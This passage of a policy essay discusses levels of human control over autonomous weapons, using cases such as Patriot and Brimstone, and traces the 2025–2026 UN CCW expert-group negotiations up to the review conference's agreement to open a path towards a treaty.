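| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can veto | By agreed exception, for defence against equipment only |
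| 5 | Software selects and attacks within limits set beforehand | Only if the time and area are so narrow that a person in effect chose the target |

They argue that human control must serve three purposes. A person must be able to catch mistakes that the software would miss, someone must be answerable if an attack is unlawful, and a moral agent must take any decision to kill. No single level of control serves all three for every weapon, so each exception would depend on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon less predictable, so they would favour the two highest levels of control.

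The brigade's munition would normally have to wait for an operator to choose a target. If it searched for an hour without a link, it would be at level 5, which they would forbid, although the French committee could accept it as a PALWS with suitable safeguards. They also reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control when planning an attack. They think this may work for a bridge in a known position, but not for targets that a munition finds along the way.

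A strict default puts the burden of proof on the state that wants less control. It also partly solves the problem of the careless general, because he would have broken a clear rule even if no subordinate had committed a crime. If he had only a general duty to take "feasible" precautions, he could argue about what was feasible.

But the exceptions don't obviously cover the safest cases. Patriot's automatic mode would fit level 4, since it defends against equipment and an operator can veto a shot, yet it contributed to the death of a Navy pilot in 2003. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that automation bias is worse when a person can only override the machine. A level also describes who acts but not how well, so an exhausted operator who approves a target every few seconds still meets level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for better training and for displays that explain the software's choices, but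 these are much harder for other states to check.

The example of the British Brimstone missile can support either side. The missile had a mode in which it searched for targets in a set area. The Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it urgently sought a version that let a person pick the target by laser. This shows that armed forces themselves can find autonomous search unacceptable. But the force tightened control to suit one war, and did so without an international agreement, which is roughly what opponents of a fixed level of control say commanders should do.

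The United States has been among those opponents. In 2019, according to Miller, its delegation told the UN group of experts that "meaningful human control" "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". It thought the main question was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A fixed level of control could also protect fewer civilians in some cases. If software recognised tanks more reliably than a tired operator, requiring the operator to choose each target might lead to more mistakes.

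The case for letting commanders set the degree of control is stronger for air defence than for a munition that can spend half an hour searching for a target. It also depends on commanders being held accountable for poor choices, but the doctrine of command responsibility often does not cover them when the operator has committed no crime.

### The UN talks

States have been negotiating over this choice in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. In 2025 the chair of the expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he offered the alternative that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly and beforehand.

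The GGE on LAWS used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its draft of December 2025. The phrase lets commanders vary control with the situation, but it doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair's team moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. That made it easier for a state to argue that the duty was new and did not yet bind anyone.

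In its comments on the July 2026 draft, the ICRC (2026) supported paragraph 36, which required human judgement and control and listed four practical measures. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep it. On 3 September the chair circulated a revision he described as a compromise on the human role. He deleted one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty while "should" might weaken existing duties. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Switzerland called the revision the minimum basis for going further. France said it could live with the text, and Armenia welcomed its continued reference to "a responsible human chain of command and control".

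The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Accounts differ somewhat on how much human control the text kept. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, reported that the group had dropped wording on human control and protection. But a UN transcript shows that on the last day Türkiye was still commenting on references to control and human judgement "throughout the text". Türkiye stated for the record that these references set no new legal standard. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, a reading that would leave commanders much of their present freedom.

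The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without its operator intervening. This description is much broader than the French definition of LAWS and would include many PALWS. The chair explained that a system's capability matters, rather than the purpose engineers designed it for. He also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that personnel have identified themselves, from a category of targets within which the software chooses. A munition sent to find any tank in a valley would therefore count as autonomous.

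In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but the final one only requires them to operate together. Read literally, it could cover sensors and software that might feed a target to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to include them in legal reviews of new weapons. The target-ranking program at brigade headquarters could be among the software covered.

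Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that at the CCW's review conference, on 21 November, states agreed only to open a path towards an international agreement on regulating these weapons.

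Most of the states wanted the agreement to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition. Both countries have argued that existing law is enough. Because the CCW works by consensus, either could also block a strict default level of control in any agreement that follows.
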